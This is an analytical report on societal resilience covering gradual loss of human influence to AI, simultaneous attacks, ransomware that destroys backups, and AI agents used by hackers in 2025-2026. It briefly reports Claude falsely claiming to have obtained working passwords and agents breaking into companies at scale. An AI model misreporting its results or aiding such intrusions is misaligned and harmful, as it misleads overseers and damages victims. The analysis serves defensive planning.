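Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If a government treats people badly enough, they can stop cooperating, and the police or the army can refuse orders. Some governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to respond to them less. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to become less responsive in a similar way if most tax revenue comes from the profits of AI systems and AI systems also do much of the work of officials, police and soldiers.

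Trying to fix one part of the problem can make another part worse. If AI replaced most workers, a government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. This could prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on their work or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because it would solve an economic problem by making people rely even more on the government to keep acting in their interests.

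Governments could limit what AI systems may decide or own, but the more such limits cost, the more companies would gain by evading them. A country that kept strict limits might also fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits mostly as stopgaps and write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

People could lose influence to AI systems for a long time before anything looks wrong. In the milder version of this scenario, people grow richer, crime falls and public services improve, so the figures governments usually watch would all be encouraging even as people's influence over the economy and the state shrinks. In the more extreme version, AI systems later outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities, and by then people have lost the means to change course.

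The comparison with oil states gives the argument some support but also suggests a limit. Norway was an established democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one. Strong institutions can evidently survive a large source of income that doesn't come from citizens' work. However, Norway still needs people to staff its ministries, courts and army, so it has not undergone the full change that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

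### Does slow change leave time to correct it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, describe societies that slide towards disaster with little resistance. He argues that they include feedback loops that make harms worse but leave out those that slow them down, as when people notice what is happening to them, interpret it and organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects more of this, since many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising. He also thinks that Europe, China and the United States will adopt AI differently, which makes a uniform, worldwide loss of human influence less likely.

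This is a strong objection to any forecast in which people stay passive, but a weaker reason to expect their resistance to succeed. Jedlička himself says the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. The writers could pressure the studios because the studios needed scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of power. Slow change leaves time to resist, but resistance is most likely to work early, while a strike still hurts and before most people feel any harm.

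It would help to know whether this period was ending. Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures, and for each one the table below adds what would count as a warning and how the measure could mislead.

| What to measure | Warning sign | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The share of national income that goes to workers, about 60% in the United States for over a century | A lasting fall, with governments living mainly on taxes from AI | People may keep their influence as voters or shareholders |
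| The share of major company decisions that AI systems make | Managers can no longer explain or reverse the decisions | A person may approve every decision without examining it |
| The complexity of laws and AI's part in writing them | Officials and judges need AI to tell them what the law means | Many laws were hard to understand before AI |
| The effect of democratic decisions on what happens | Elections and court rulings no longer change much | Governments ignored voters before AI too |

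The first three measures mainly track how much work AI systems do, which can increase without humans losing influence. A company might let AI order all its supplies and still be able to stop it the same day. Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. The last measure tracks human influence more directly but is also the hardest to quantify.

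Kasirzadeh proposes that separate bodies monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. This could reveal a combination of harms that no single body would consider alarming. But somebody would still have to act on the findings, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that anyone could.

A more direct test is to try a correction on a small scale. A ministry could switch off an AI system for a week and see whether its staff can still do the work. Governments could also record how long it takes to withdraw a system after a court or parliament rules against it. If that time grew from six months to three years while AI took over more of the work, people would be losing the ability to correct the problem, even if the economy was growing and nobody had yet complained of harm.

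## Many attacks at once

A society can notice a threat early and still lack the people and equipment to deal with it. Emergency planners save money by sharing reserves. When a hurricane hits one American state, others send it crews, generators and nurses under a standing agreement, and expect the same in return. In spring 2020 Oregon lent New York 140 ventilators, which it could spare because the first wave of COVID-19 had hit New York much harder. This sharing depends on disasters striking only a few places at a time.

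### What a shared reserve can cover

Suppose ten regions each have 20 units of spare capacity, where a unit might be a repair crew or a staffed hospital bed. If a disaster puts an extra load of 150 units on one region, its own reserve covers only 13%, but the ten regions together can cover all of it with their 200 units. If all ten regions face that load at once, they need 1,500 units in total, and about 87% of the need goes unmet.

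| Regions hit | Extra load | Share of the load unmet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | none |
| 2 | 300 | 33% |
| 5 | 750 | 73% |
| 10 | 1,500 | 87% |

The shared reserve cannot cover two simultaneous disasters. If ten happen at once, sharing does not help, because every region needs its own 20 units.

The arrangement still makes sense for accidents and bad weather. If each region had an independent 1% chance of a disaster in any given week, two or more would be hit in the same week about once every four and a half years, and all ten practically never. But an attacker can deliberately hit all ten at once, and a pandemic or a flaw in software that everyone uses can do the same without anyone intending it.

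### Queues and overload

Services slow down well before they are full. Consider a repair team that takes a day over an average job, with calls arriving at random and jobs of varying length. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average wait before the team starts a job is

u / (1 − u) days

where u is the share of the time the team is busy. The wait is one day if the team is busy half the time, four days at 80% and 19 days at 95%. Going from 80% to 95% takes only 19% more calls, but it makes the wait almost five times as long. If calls arrive faster than the team can deal with them, the queue keeps growing.

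This happens because a team can't save its idle hours for later. When several calls come in together, a queue forms, and the team needs a quiet spell to clear it, which a busy team rarely gets. Larger teams have shorter waits at the same level of use, but their waits also rise steeply as use approaches 100%.

In May 2021 ransomware hit a health system in San Diego, and many of its patients went elsewhere. Christian Dameff and colleagues found that two nearby emergency departments saw 15% more patients a day. Median waiting room time rose by 48%, and the number of people who left without being seen more than doubled.

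Overload also creates more work. Patients get sicker while they wait and then need longer treatment, tired staff make mistakes, and intruders can steal more data when nobody has time to remove them. Sameer Kadri and colleagues studied COVID-19 patients in 558 American hospitals between March and August 2020 and estimated that almost a quarter of the deaths might be due to surging caseloads. Other differences between the hospitals may explain part of this, but even half that share would be many deaths.

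### The "wildfire" pandemic

In Gopal and colleagues' "Wildfire" scenario, a disease frightens workers into staying at home just as the need for them increases. During a lockdown, the workers who supply everyone else would mostly have nothing better than N95 masks, which in practice block 79–90% of coronavirus particles when worn correctly and 57–86% when worn loosely. Gopal and colleagues think workers could reasonably refuse that risk if the disease was very likely to kill them and their families. Some households would then run out of supplies and go out to look for more, spreading the disease and giving other workers more reason to stay at home.

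Workers' beliefs about the danger matter as much as the danger itself. Stories of people who went to work and brought a fatal infection home could keep others from going in, even while cases were falling.

Gopal and colleagues rank services by how soon their failure would cause society to break down. Food, water, power and law enforcement come first. Maintenance and making parts become essential within weeks to months, as machines break down and stocks run out. A country could not count on importing parts, because most international trade would probably have stopped. Losing the workers who make and distribute fertiliser would take longer to have an effect, but Gopal and colleagues estimate that it would cause three billion deaths from starvation.

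They rank healthcare lower than one might expect. If every doctor and nurse stayed at home, everyone who needed urgent care would die, but most of the population would survive. Without water, most would not. In a shortage, they would therefore give protective equipment to waterworks staff before hospital staff. They acknowledge that this could make other workers less willing to take risks if they can't get medical care.

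It is hard to know how many people would refuse to work. In a survey of 308 public health workers in Maryland, published by Ran Balicer and colleagues in 2006, 46% said they would probably not report for duty in an influenza pandemic. The great majority of essential workers kept working during COVID-19, so surveys like this may overstate how many would refuse. But Gopal and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 killed only about 0.25% of the people it infected, so workers' willingness to face that risk is weak evidence of what they would do if a disease killed a third of the people it infected.

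### Several pathogens at once

Esvelt also worries that a single attacker might start several pandemics at once. He argues that so many outbreaks would be hard to contain even with the harshest lockdowns. If health authorities had an independent 90% chance of containing each of ten outbreaks, they would have only a 35% chance of containing them all.

Several pathogens at once would stretch medical defences in a similar way, since a test or vaccine usually works against only one. Five pathogens would need five vaccines, each with its own trials, and the same factories would have to make them all and the same nurses give them. If nurses could vaccinate a country against one disease in four months, five diseases might take 20 months, unless scientists could combine the vaccines in one injection, as they have for some childhood diseases. A laboratory can check one swab for several viruses, but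 only after scientists have designed a test for each. Doctors would also struggle to tell the diseases apart, and a patient who had recovered from one could still catch the others.

Staying at home and cleaning indoor air work against many airborne diseases at once, so the effort does not multiply with the number of diseases. But these measures must be strict enough for the most contagious disease and last until the slowest one is under control.

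Esvelt did not think this outcome especially likely. In 2022, he knew of no publicly identified virus that was a credible candidate for starting a new pandemic. He still argued that governments should prepare for it, as they do for nuclear war, because even a tiny chance is intolerable.

### Failures with a common cause

Computers that share a component can also fail together. In *Handling Pandemic-Scale Cyber Threats*, Shostack and Dykstra (2024) define a pandemic-scale cyber event mainly as one that forces every member of a large group to live or work differently for at least a month. They expect such an event no more than once every few decades and think none has happened yet. The Slammer worm does not qualify, because it did not force ordinary users to change their habits for long.

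One of their imagined cases is a flaw in the routers at the core of the internet that no software patch can fix. Network operators would have to replace thousands of them, but manufacturers are set up to supply only a handful of large routers a day. At ten a day, replacing 5,000 routers would take 500 days. In 2012, hackers wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, which was able to reinstall the software. If the hackers had also overwritten the built-in code that starts each machine, the company might have had to buy 30,000 new computers.

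The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 falls short of this definition because most people only had to follow a set of repair steps once. It is still a clear example of common-mode failure, although a faulty update caused it rather than an attack. The 8.5 million computers that crashed were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines, banks and hospitals depended on many of them. CrowdStrike's corrected update could not reach computers that no longer started, so technicians typically had to start each one in a special mode and delete the faulty file. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a 48-digit recovery key, and some organisations had stored their keys on servers that had crashed too.

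If each repair took 15 minutes, a company with 10,000 crashed computers would need 2,500 hours of work, or 50 hours from each of 50 technicians. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of its customers' Windows machines were running again six days after the crash. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because it had trouble restoring the system that assigns its crews.

A backup does not help if it runs the same software as the main system and fails with it. If two servers each have an independent 1% chance of failing on a given day, both will fail on the same day about once in 10,000 days. But if both receive the same faulty update, they fail together. An attacker who controlled the update system could also erase the machines, and would not send a fix.

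Shostack and Dykstra know of no American plan for an event on the scale they describe. They say it is unclear which agency would lead the response to a flaw in every smartphone. They add that people might not receive repair instructions, because broadcasters and newspapers also depend on the internet. They estimate that a small team could write a first plan in a few months.

Defenders who rush may also cause failures of this kind. In autumn 2026, outages affected Microsoft services, banks and American air traffic control. Many people blamed AI attacks, but TechRadar's *We are too busy currently* tentatively suggests that companies and agencies broke their own systems by rushing out updates to stay ahead of such attacks.

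### AI agents and the limits of labour

Until recently, a shortage of skilled people limited the number of organisations that hackers could attack at once. An AI agent can do much of their work, and a hacker can run many copies of it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work. Only a few of the attempts succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

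A year later, a single person could do more. From 25 September 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker directed AI agents at more than 1,200 websites, using instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters, according to NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*. The agents broke into sites belonging to over 100 companies, typically taking about 23 hours for each break-in. A hundred such break-ins add up to 2,300 hours, which is more than a year's work for one person at 40 hours a week. The agents took about three weeks, including failed attempts. Snorre Fagerland, the security researcher who discovered the campaign, estimated that the AI had cost about $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in.

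Other hackers worked in similar ways. One used 12 agents to target hundreds of organisations in 11 countries and copied case records from Taipei's emergency dispatch system, according to Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks*. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes hackers as becoming "AI agent babysitters".

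The companies that help victims of cyberattacks soon ran out of staff. On 29 October alone, the Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had between January and June, according to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026), which carries a Reuters survey of 16 companies. Many of them said attacks rose by between 30% and 100% that month. Even 30% more work is too much for a team that is already busy 80% of the time, because it would then need to be busy 104% of the time.

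The surge was uneven. Rapid7 saw 41% more incidents than a year earlier but no increase in severe ones. Incidents did not rise at Sophos or Huntress, though Sophos billed 23% more hours. All these firms benefit when people are afraid of hackers, so their figures deserve some caution. But several of them turned away paying customers, which is harder to dismiss.

Some criminals could not keep up either. When one American company agreed to pay a ransom, the hackers replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." AI had made break-ins much faster, but apparently people still had to collect the ransoms.

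### Can anyone coordinate so many attacks?

Most of these attempts fail. The Chinese-speaking hacker succeeded with about 8% of his targets. Realtid's *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag*, a Swedish report on the same case, puts the typical success rate of the AI hacking tools that Fagerland's company has followed at about 10%. If an attacker needed to break into ten particular power companies and had an independent 10% chance with each, his chance of breaking into all ten would be one in ten billion.

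However, a criminal who will accept any hundred victims out of 1,200 can succeed even if 90% of his attacks fail. A determined attacker can also keep trying. If every attempt on a power company had an independent 10% chance of success, twenty attempts on each of ten companies would give him an 88% chance of succeeding against any one of them and a 27% chance of succeeding against all ten. In practice, later attempts would be less likely to work, since a company that resisted the first ten probably has good defences, but a low success rate per attempt is not much protection against somebody who can easily try again.

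A better reason for doubt is that breaking into a website is much easier than disabling an essential service. SharkNinja, one of the hacked companies, said the hacker had reached only a separate site with product support information. Nicholas Butts, a Microsoft official quoted in NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, says that attackers still rely on flaws that have existed for years, and that AI does not yet hack better than the best humans.

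Timing is also difficult for attackers, because break-ins succeed on different days and responders can deal with them one by one. Attackers can avoid this by keeping their access secret until they have enough of it, as Volt Typhoon appears to have done in American infrastructure, and then acting everywhere on the same day. But the longer they wait, the more likely they are to make a mistake that exposes the whole campaign. Fagerland could watch his hacker at work because the control panels were open to anyone on the internet. The operator with 12 agents left a server containing more than 90,000 files exposed. He still had to coordinate the agents himself, although the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated with each other.

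The October surge needed no coordinator, because many unconnected criminals had access to similar tools at about the same time, and that was enough to fill the responders' schedules. Disabling power or water across a whole country would be much harder, and the failed attempts are good evidence that few attackers could do it today.

### How far the remedies go

Triage, which means treating the most urgent cases first, makes the best use of the available capacity. In the ten regions with 1,500 units of need and 200 units of capacity, suppose treatment would certainly save 200 of the patients and would save each of the other 1,300 one time in ten. Doctors who treated people in order of arrival would save about 44 lives. If they could identify the 200 urgent cases and treat those first, they would save all 200, but they would still have to leave 1,300 patients untreated.

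Firms that respond to cyberattacks put customers with standing contracts first and turn down most others, Charles Carmakal of Mandiant says in Hindustan Times' *Google, CrowdStrike and Kroll struggle to handle surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*. *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) describes how Greg Davison spent a weekend taking calls from companies under attack and found that the firms he called for help were at capacity. Under this system, a small hospital without a contract may wait longer than a large shop with one. Governments could pay for a reserve of responders that gives priority to essential services, though many of these responders would have little to do in normal times.

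Using different systems prevents some failures from happening together. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in any given program. If all ten regions run the same program, there is a 10% chance that they all fail at once. If they use five different programs, with two regions on each, that chance drops to one in 100,000. The chance that at least two regions fail rises to 41%, because the attacker now has five programs to try, but losing two regions would leave only a third of the load unmet, compared with 87% if all ten failed.

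AI makes diversity less effective if it helps attackers find flaws in every program. If each program had a 60% chance of failing, all five would fail together about 8% of the time. Different products may also contain the same parts. Log4j, a free component that records what a program does, turned out in 2021 to have a severe flaw that affected thousands of products from different companies.

Local self-sufficiency reduces the need for help from elsewhere. Giving every region enough capacity for its own disaster would take 1,500 units instead of 200, and nearly all of them would usually be idle. This is affordable for food, water and spare parts, which can sit in a warehouse, but much less so for nurses and engineers. Sweden asks households to be able to manage on their own for at least a week. Gopal and colleagues want governments to find out which parts the essential services depend on,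 stockpile them, and make sure that somebody in the country can produce more. They would also reorganise work so that fewer people share a room. Crews who repair cables, for instance, can often work apart from others and would need no special protective equipment, which would leave more for everyone else. (The equipment itself belongs among the defences that work without a warning.)

AI can also relieve the shortage of responders. Fagerland advises companies to test everything they have online with the same kind of agents that attackers use, so that there are fewer break-ins to investigate. If AI took over 60% of the hours in an investigation, the same staff could handle two and a half times as many cases. That would help a lot, but not quite enough for Sygnia, which reported three times as many attacks in October as a year earlier. The remaining 40% of the work limits how many cases staff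 can handle, and it may include replacing equipment or starting thousands of computers by hand.

Butts recommends using AI for speed while people keep control of the important decisions. Those decisions take time, so responders would have to make some of them before an emergency, such as which systems an AI agent may disconnect without human approval. They would also need to avoid depending on a single AI model, because an outage, or a trick that worked on it, could disable many response teams at once.

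## Attackers who strike at recovery itself

A human attacker can study a recovery plan, find out what it relies on and attack that first. They can also wait until repairs begin and attack again. Most recovery plans are based on experience with storms, fires and worn-out parts, which damage whatever happens to be in the way. A flood that ruins a hospital's main computers may also ruin its backups, but only by chance.

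### Three backups and one password

Suppose a company keeps three backups, each with an independent 5% chance of being unusable when needed. The chance that all three fail is one in 8,000. But if a single administrator account can delete all three, and an intruder has a 5% chance of taking over that account, the chance of losing every backup rises to about one in 20, which is 400 times as high.

A fourth backup under the same account would hardly help, because the intruder could delete it too. Moving one of the existing three to a separate account would help much more. The intruder would still have a 5% chance of deleting the other two, but the separate backup would also have to fail, so the chance of losing everything would drop to roughly 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400.

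Stolen accounts are a realistic worry. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware, found that 79% of the attacks began with criminals stealing login details or using ones they already had. Among victims for whom stolen details were the main cause, 97% already asked for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, on at least some systems.

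### How often criminals go for the backups

Criminals have a reason to destroy backups, because a victim with good backups has less reason to pay a ransom. Adam's *The impact of compromised backups on ransomware outcomes* reports on an early 2024 Sophos survey of 2,974 victims. Attackers tried to reach the backups in 94% of cases, and 57% of those attempts succeeded. The success rate was 79% against energy and utility companies, which other services need for their own recovery, and 30% against technology and telecommunications companies.

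| | Attackers reached the backups | Backups stayed intact |
|---|---|---|
| Median cost of recovery | $3 million | $375,000 |
| Recovered fully within a week | 26% | 46% |
| Paid the ransom to recover data | 67% | 36% |

The lost backups probably do not explain the whole difference in cost, because organisations that protect their backups poorly may well have other weaknesses that would also make an attack more expensive. A 2023 survey by Veeam, which sells backup software, found that attackers targeted backups in nearly the same share of attacks (93%) but had a success rate of 75%, according to Computer Weekly's *Almost all ransomware attacks target backups, says Veeam*.

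Police records are more independent than surveys by companies that sell protection. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) studied 481 attacks on organisations, using files from the Dutch police and a company that helps victims. Victims who could fully restore their backups were much less likely to pay. The University of Twente, where Meurs did this research, put the difference at up to 27.4 times. Cyentia's *Mitigating Ransomware's Impact, Vol. 1*, based on nearly 1,300 investigations, also found that working backups were the most important factor, but they reduced the likelihood of payment by only 20%. Four out of five victims in that sample paid. Both studies found that backups make payment less likely, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

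Most ransomware victims get their data back. In the 2026 survey, 66% of those whose data the attackers had encrypted restored it from backups, up from 54% a year earlier, and only 2% recovered nothing. However, 48% paid the ransom, and paying helps only if the attacker wants money. An attacker who wanted to keep a country's hospitals shut would have no reason to sell them the decryption key.

Even intact backups need working servers to restore them to, so attackers can delay recovery by destroying the servers. Criminals attacked the British Library in October 2023, and Databarracks' *Anatomy of a Crisis* (2026) says they encrypted its onsite backups. Secure copies of the digital collections survived, but the attackers had also destroyed some of the servers to prevent recovery. The British Library's *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024) describes this as the most damaging part of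 the attack, because the library had nowhere to restore its data. Several of its main programs were also too old to run on the new, more secure equipment. According to Databarracks' *Key resilience lessons*, the recovery was still going on more than two years later.

### One surviving copy at Maersk

In June 2017 NotPetya, a destructive worm posing as ransomware, spread through tax software that companies used in Ukraine. It infected the Odessa office of Maersk, the Danish shipping company, and then its worldwide network, destroying 49,000 laptops. Andrew Powell, who became Maersk's head of information security a year later, said most of the damage took seven minutes, according to Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*.

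The worm also destroyed the copies of Maersk's directory, the database of its users and what each of them may open. Maersk could not rebuild its network without the directory. The company had never expected to lose the main directory and the backups together, but the backups were online, and Powell said the worm's designers had built it specifically to destroy online backups.

One copy of Maersk's directory survived in Lagos because a power cut had taken the office offline. (Andy Greenberg's account in *Wired* puts the office in Ghana.) Staff removed the drive and flew it to Europe, where Maersk used it to restore the directory. This took nine days. Adam Banks, who ran the response, estimates that the copy saved up to four weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*.

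Smaller dependencies also slowed Maersk's recovery. The internet-based phones were down, and the index of the backups was on an infected server. Maersk planned to hand out clean software on USB sticks, but no shop had enough. The Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017) reported that staff kept cargo moving with WhatsApp, Twitter and Post-it notes.

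Maersk's first statements made the recovery look quicker and cheaper than Banks later described. Fortune (2017) reported that the key applications were working again within a week and that the company expected all 1,500 to be working a week later. Banks says the recovery took three months. In *World's biggest shipping company counts cost of cyberattack* (2017), Maersk put the cost at $250–300 million, while Banks puts it at $700 million, excluding lost revenue.

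Maersk was lucky in other ways. The worm did not infect its mainframes or data storage, and its ships could still sail. Deloitte and IBM supplied 10,000 extra people, who might not have been available if the worm had crippled many more companies of Maersk's size. Maersk was also not the intended target. Western governments later concluded that Russia had aimed the attack at Ukraine. An attacker who had studied Maersk could have waited to strike until the power came back in Lagos.

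### Restarting a dead power grid

Most large power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can start. After a total blackout, operators therefore begin with the few stations that can start alone, such as a hydroelectric dam or a gas turbine with its own diesel generator. This is called a black start. The first station sends power down a line to a larger one to start it. Operators then reconnect customers a block at a time. Supply and demand have to stay nearly equal, so if operators reconnect a city too quickly, safety systems may shut everything down again. Once several separate areas are running steadily, operators match their timing and join them together.

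Each step in restarting the grid requires people in different places to communicate. Control-room operators have to direct power stations and crews at substations, but phone masts and substation equipment run on batteries during a blackout, many of which last only a few hours. Backup generators can run longer if someone delivers diesel, though the pumps at the fuel depot may need electricity too. If a restart takes too long, it therefore becomes harder to complete.

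Very few power stations may be able to start without power from the grid. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, Portugal had two such stations under contract. Both eventually worked, and the country had power again by around midnight. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, the state's grid came within minutes of collapse. *The Wall Street Journal* later found that nine of the 13 generators Texas mainly relied on for a restart had trouble at some point during the storm. If the grid had collapsed, the cold and lack of fuel that helped cause the emergency would also have delayed the recovery.

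Attackers have tried to delay repairs. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They also wiped computers, disabled equipment that let the control rooms operate switches remotely, and flooded a call centre so that customers could not report the outage. Crews restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and working the switches by hand. They could do this because the switches still had manual controls and the crews knew how to use them. A more automated company with fewer staff might have taken much longer.

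Larger recoveries under attack have also succeeded. On 23 November 2022, Russian missiles blacked out much of Ukraine and disconnected all the nuclear stations under Ukrainian control. Engineers had reconnected the stations by 25 November, although shortages continued and Russia kept attacking the grid all winter. Ukraine had help from abroad, including spare transformers and electricity from its neighbours, that would not be available if those neighbours had also lost power.

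### False instructions

Recovery also depends on people believing what officials tell them. Late one night in April 2017, someone set off all 156 emergency sirens in Dallas when there was no emergency. Residents made more than 4,000 calls to 911 in a few hours. Some waited minutes for an answer, and anyone with a real emergency had to wait in the same queue.

False reports can misdirect responders in the same way. If half the calls to a fire service are fake and dispatchers can't tell which, half the engines will go where nobody needs them. Fake instructions to the public may do more lasting damage. If an attacker sends nine convincing fake warnings for every real one, a resident who ignores them all will be right nine times out of ten but will miss the real warning.

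AI makes such messages easier to produce and harder to recognise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) notes that leading AI systems can generate realistic synthetic media, and it lists crisis communication protocols among the preparations governments need. Under such a protocol, an evacuation order might be valid only if it also appears on a particular radio station, or a fire chief who receives an unusual order might have to call back on a number he already has. People need to know the protocol before the emergency, because a message announcing a new way to check messages could itself be fake.

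Improvised channels have worked well so far. The British Library's crisis team met on WhatsApp because email was down, and Powell said WhatsApp was the most helpful tool in Maersk's recovery. Maersk has since made such tools part of its contingency planning, according to Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*. That is sensible, but WhatsApp may have been safe in 2017 partly because attackers had no reason to expect Maersk to depend on it.

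### Planning for an opponent who chooses

Planners often estimate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. The Federation of American Scientists organises its report around this formula. The formula works well for storms, whose frequency does not depend on where people build walls. In a 2008 article, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected to using it for terrorism, because the chance that terrorists attack a particular target depends on how well other targets are defended.

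Attacker-defender models avoid this problem by treating the two sides as players who move in turn. Gerald Brown and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School in California described several in *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (2006). In the fullest version, the defender first decides what to protect. The attacker sees this and picks the attack that will do the most damage. The defender then runs whatever is left as well as possible. The best defence is the one that minimises the damage from the worst attack the attacker can still make.

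In an invented example, a region's recovery depends on three sites. Losing the fuel depot would cause a loss of 100 units, the equipment store 80 and the control centre 40. Each year, storms have a 1% chance of destroying the depot, 2% for the store and 10% for the control centre. The region can afford either to protect one site completely or to buy portable equipment that would reduce the loss at any site by 30%.

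| What the region buys | Average yearly loss to storms | Loss if an attacker picks the worst site |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.6 | 100 |
| Protection for the control centre | 2.6 | 100 |
| Protection for the fuel depot | 5.6 | 80 |
| Portable equipment | 4.6 | 70 |

A planner who considers only storms will protect the control centre, but that doesn't help if an attacker destroys the depot. Protecting the depot has limited benefit, because the attacker can target the equipment store instead. The portable equipment is the best defence against an attack because it is useful wherever the attack comes. For a planner concerned with both storms and attacks, the portable equipment is the better purchase in this example if the yearly chance of an attack is above about 7%.

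Real networks are much harder to analyse, because losing two sites together can do far more damage than the sum of losing each alone. There are about 75 million ways to choose five targets out of 100, so Brown and colleagues used computers to search for the worst combinations. The results are only as good as the list of targets, and nobody modelling Maersk's network in 2016 would have needed to include the power supply in Lagos.

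### Protections that an opponent may know about

Powell concluded from NotPetya that "there is no such thing as online backup any more". An intruder cannot delete an offline copy over the network. But an offline copy gets out of date, so a company that makes one every Sunday can lose up to a week of work. The copy may also contain the intruder's hidden access. If an intruder has been in the network for a year and the oldest copy is six months old, restoring any of the copies may let him back in. Reinstalling the programs from a clean source and taking only the data from the backup is safer but slower.

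Small organisations often have no offline or unalterable backups. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) notes that many back up their data every night to a device or cloud service that an intruder could also reach. It cites an estimate that 58% of backups fail during recovery, partly because of old technology and too little testing.

Separate authority means that no single person or account can destroy both the original and the backup. A company might require two people to approve any deletion, or have another organisation hold one copy. If an intruder has an independent 5% chance of deceiving each approver, the chance of deceiving both is 0.25%. That chance is much higher if both would believe the same fake message from their manager. Requiring two approvals can also delay recovery, so the rule should be stricter for deleting a backup than for restoring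 one.

Secrecy makes an attacker's choice harder, but recovery plans are difficult to keep secret because so many people need them. If 50 people know where a reserve is, and each has a 1% chance of revealing the location in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 39%. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from pointing out mistakes in the plan. A good plan therefore still works if the attacker has read it, and keeps only a few details secret, such as passwords and the location of one reserve.

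Deception can help when secrecy is incomplete. With one real fuel depot and four convincing decoys, an attacker who can destroy only one site has a 20% chance of choosing the real one. However, the decoys have to fool the attacker without confusing the drivers who need the fuel, and they don't help against someone who can hit all five sites.

Rehearsal is probably the best value of these measures, because it finds dependencies that nobody has written down. A rehearsal might have shown Maersk that its index of backups was stored on a server it would have to rebuild. If a recovery has ten steps and each has an independent 95% chance of working, the whole recovery has a 60% chance. Raising each step to 99% brings it to 90%. Having a team play the attacker makes the exercise more realistic. In 2018 DARPA did this on Plum Island, off New York, where engineers had to restart a small dead power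 grid while hackers tried to stop them.

### What attackers don't know and what they risk

It is useful for planners to assume that an attacker will always find the worst weakness, but real attackers make mistakes. In December 2016 hackers cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. The security company Dragos later concluded that they had also tried to disable safety devices, so that equipment might be damaged when engineers restored the power. The attempt failed because of an error in the hackers' program. To sabotage a recovery, an attacker needs to know in detail how the victim would carry it out, and usually can't test the plan first.

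Ransomware gangs also have to guess how much a victim can pay, and they often lower their demands as they learn more, according to Meurs and colleagues. They search stolen files for clues, and one of the first things they look for is the victim's insurance policy, according to TechRadar's *Ransomware operators are demanding more if they detect cyber-insurance*. AI will probably make this search easier. The British Library's attackers copied nearly half a million documents, far more than a small gang would want to read, but an AI agent could search them all for the recovery plan.

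Attackers also have reason to fear retaliation. Dutch police disrupt about half of the ransomware groups they act against, and the others usually continue on a smaller scale, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch police disrupt half of ransomware operations, finds embedded PHD student*. States have more to lose, which may be one reason Volt Typhoon's access to American infrastructure has not led to a blackout.

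Retaliation deters much less when the attacker is out of reach. American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020 over NotPetya and other attacks, but Russia does not extradite its citizens. Someone who expects to die in the attack has little to fear from a court, and threats of punishment might not deter a rogue AI system at all.

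## When defence costs far more than attack

A society can see an attack coming, know how to stop it and still be unable to afford the defence. It has to pay to protect every target an attacker might choose, while the attacker pays for only one attack.

### One ratio for each conflict

Political scientists usually express the offence-defence balance as a ratio of costs. If an invader must spend $3 million on forces to beat a country that has spent $1 million on defence, the ratio is 3:1 and favours the defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that this definition implicitly assumes the ratio stays constant, so that $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million. The ratio may well change as both sides spend more.

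The ratio also depends on what the attacker wants. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical mountainous country with a small population. An invader has to spend three times as much as the country does to seize half of it, but only the same amount to seize all of it, because the defenders then have to spread their forces thin. Similarly, the ratio is much more favourable to a criminal who is willing to attack any hundred companies than to one who wants to shut down a particular power station.

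*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that estimates of the cost of mounting a cyberattack vary widely. Attacks can be expensive too, so high spending on defence doesn't prove that attackers have the advantage.

### Defences that people can copy

A fence, a guard or a backup generator protects only one site. Protecting 10,000 sites this way at $1 million each costs $10 billion. But if all the sites run the same program, writing and testing a fix for it might cost $10 million, or $1,000 per site, because copying the fix costs almost nothing.

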